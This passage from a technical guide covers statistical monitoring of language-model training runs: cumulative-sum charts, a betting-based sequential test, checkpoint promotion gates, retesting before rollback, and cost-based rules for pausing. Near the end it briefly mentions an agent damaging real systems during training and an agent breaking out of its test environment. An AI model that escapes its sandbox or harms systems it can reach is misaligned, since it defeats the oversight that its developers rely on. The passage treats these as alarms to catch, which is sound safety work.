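| Two scores in a row at least 5 points down | 1 | 52 | 6.0 |
| Cumulative sum over 10.5 points | 1 | 52 | 4.7 |
| One score at least 2.5 points down | 16 | 54 | 1.0 |

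At about the same rate of false pauses, the cumulative sum detects the fall roughly two checks sooner than a single threshold. It uses fewer than five answers per question, compared with 16 for the most precise rule. But if the team tests every 50 steps, the model trains for about 235 steps before the alarm, instead of 50 with the 16-answer rule. The cumulative sum suits slow, moderate declines where testing takes a lot of compute. If continuing the run would do a lot of harm, more answers per check are worth the extra compute.

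A team has to keep the baseline up to date. If the model has improved from 40% to 50% and then drops to 45%, a chart with a baseline of 40% will stay at zero.

### A test that allows repeated looks

An ordinary significance test has its stated error rate only if the team chooses the number of questions beforehand and looks at the result once. A worried team may look after 30 questions, add another 30, and stop when the difference becomes significant. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models and looked at the results 200 times. Rankings with a nominal 5% error rate contained at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs.

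Their alternative uses an imaginary gambler. Here is how it works for the checkpoints at steps 400 and 450 if the questions are drawn independently from a large supply.

1. The gambler starts with one unit of money and chooses a fraction λ of it to stake on every question. The bet is that the older checkpoint will do better.
2. Both checkpoints answer the next question. If only the older one is right, the gambler's money grows by the fraction λ. If only the newer one is right, it shrinks by the same fraction. If both are right or both are wrong, it does not change:

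   new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (older score − newer score))

3. The team repeats this for each question and may look at the wealth at any time. If the wealth ever reaches 20, the team declares that the newer checkpoint is worse.

If the newer checkpoint is at least as good, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler's average wealth can't rise above one unit. Suppose the gambler stops playing when their wealth reaches 20 units. If the chance of that were above 1/20, the average would exceed one unit. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%, however often the team checks the results. For an error rate of at most α, the threshold is 1/α.

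The best stake depends on the size of the real difference, which the team doesn't know. Khosravi and Huo therefore average the wealth of five gamblers with stakes of 3%, 6%, 12%, 25% and 50%. The scores can take any value from 0 to 1, so the method also works with each checkpoint's average over several answers per question.

Being able to check the results at any time means that the test requires stronger evidence. Suppose that only the newer checkpoint has solved 20 of the questions so far. For the average wealth to reach 20, there must be 44 questions that only the older one has solved, while an ordinary one-sided test, used once at the same error rate, requires 32. If the older checkpoint wins every question on which they differ, the average wealth reaches 20 after 11 wins. On AIME with one answer per question, that would be a 37-point drop, so the method is most useful when the team has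 hundreds of questions.

This controls the error rate only for repeated looks at one pair of checkpoints. Each new checkpoint starts a new test, and the overall error rate has to cover all the tests. For ten planned comparisons with an overall rate of 5%, each test must reach a wealth of 200, which raises the requirement in the example from 44 questions to 51.

A team could instead accumulate evidence across checkpoints. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes such a test for a model that keeps changing after deployment. The test raises an alarm when the lower bound on the changing model's average error exceeds the upper bound on the original model's error. This can show that the model has become worse overall, but not which checkpoint caused the decline. A long healthy stretch also delays the alarm, because a late failure must first outweigh the good results before it.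 The cumulative sum avoids this delay because it never goes below zero.

When a training run's evaluations are scheduled in advance, dividing the error rate among the checks is simpler than the gambler's test and usually loses little power. The gambler's test is more useful for retesting, when the team wants to keep adding questions until the result is clear.

### Verma's promotion gates

Verma approaches the problem from the other side, with conditions that a checkpoint must meet before a team adopts it (chapter 131, starting on p. 490). They are one practitioner's proposal, based on training runs on one or a few GPUs:

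- The checkpoint beats the base model on a held-out test by more than the measured variation between seeds can explain.
- The test has at least 500 questions. If it has fewer, the team re-evaluates.
- The base model takes the test with the same script. A published leaderboard score does not count.
- Rewards still vary between answers to the same question. If all the answers earn the same reward, the model has nothing to learn from them.
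- The model has not drifted too far from its starting point, with a ceiling taken from earlier stable runs.
- No more than about 5% of responses have formatting or tool-call errors.

Verma uses a different rule for entropy, a measure of how varied the model's token choices are. A model can lose entropy while getting better, so low entropy alone leads only to an extra test on other tasks. Low entropy blocks the checkpoint only if the rewards have also stopped varying and the held-out score has stopped improving. Verma also advises setting the thresholds before the run and having a program apply them.

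The gates require evidence that the new checkpoint has improved, while a pause rule requires evidence that something has gone wrong, so a checkpoint can fail a gate without triggering a pause. On 500 questions, a gain has to exceed the 4.4-point margin described earlier, and a true gain of 3 points would pass only about a quarter of the time. Such a failure is a good reason to delay a release but no reason to stop training.

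The gates can't replace a pause rule, because they compare a checkpoint with the base model. A checkpoint that gained 20 points and then lost 8 would still pass easily.

### Retesting before rolling back

A team can run a small test at every check and test more extensively only when the score looks bad, so it does not have to base its decision on one score.

Suppose the team samples 4 answers per question at each check. If the score is at least 2.5 points below the baseline, the team samples 16 new answers per question and pauses the run only if the new score is also at least 2.5 points below. An unchanged model fails the first test 15% of the time and the second 2% of the time, so the chance of a false pause is about 0.3% per check, or 3% over ten checks. The procedure detects a real 5-point fall 84% of the time. On a healthy run, it uses an average of 6.4 answers per question per check.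 Sampling 16 answers every time, with the same false-pause rate, would detect the fall 92% of the time but would use two and a half times as much compute on a healthy run.

The second score must come from new answers only, because pooling them with the first four would include any bad luck that triggered the retest. Any change in the harness means retesting the older checkpoint too.

In *Critical-State RL*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed the checkpoints of a large tool-using model with single evaluations. Scores at temperature 0 varied by about 3 to 5 points between runs, and repeating the tests in a later month could shift them by another 2 to 3. To confirm an improvement, they tested both versions on the same day and measured a gain of 6.5 points. The gain was 4.4 points when they averaged three repeated tests.

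Retesting agents can be slow. For one of Verma's search agents, a full validation pass took about 68 minutes, about as long as 80 training steps. Verma therefore recommends testing only every 500 to 1,000 steps, so a real failure could continue for hundreds of steps before anyone measures it.

Training can continue during the retest, since most alarms are false and an hour of extra training is usually easy to discard. If the retest confirms the fall, the team can roll back to an earlier checkpoint or stop the run for a full investigation. Rolling back makes sense when the damage is recent and the cause is probably bad luck or a known fault, such as a wrong setting that the team has already corrected. Stopping makes more sense when the cause is unknown, because the same reward, data and software will probably produce the same failure again.

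### When a noisy warning justifies a pause

The argument for waiting assumes that a little more training does no harm, which may not be true of a model that trains as an agent with access to real systems. The model might damage those systems while the team is still collecting answers, and going back to an older checkpoint wouldn't repair them.

Let p be the probability that the model has really become worse. Pausing has the lower expected cost when

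p > cost of a false pause / (cost of a false pause + cost of a missed regression)

If a missed regression is three times as bad as a false pause, the team should pause when p is above 25%. If it is 15 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 6%.

A noisy score changes p very little. Suppose that before a check, the team puts p, the chance that the model has lost 5 points, at 5%, and the chance that nothing has changed at 95%. With one answer per question, a score exactly 5 points below the baseline is only 1.7 times as likely after a real fall as without one, so p rises from 5% to 8%. With 16 answers per question, the same score would be almost 6,000 times as likely after a real fall, and p would rise above 99%.

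At a cost ratio of 3 to 1, the noisy score justifies only a retest, but at 15 to 1 it justifies a pause. At 100 to 1, the break-even point is 1%. The 5% chance was already above that before the check, so the team should not have relied on such a weak test.

The evidence needed to justify a pause depends as much on the length of the pause as on the size of the possible harm. Stopping for an hour to retest takes much less evidence to justify than stopping for a week to investigate. Under the rule at the start of this section, a healthy run would pause about 1.5 times in ten checks. If each retest took 68 minutes, the total delay would be under two hours, which is small for a run that lasts weeks.

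The main objection is that people stop taking frequent alarms seriously. A team can reduce that risk by pausing automatically only for metrics tied to serious harm, and by restarting automatically when the retest shows no drop. For an ordinary drop in math accuracy, the team can keep training while it retests.

Some warnings also need no significance test, because they are based on a single event rather than an estimated average. If an agent breaks out of its test environment once, more samples can show how often it happens, but a low rate would not make the first case a false alarm.
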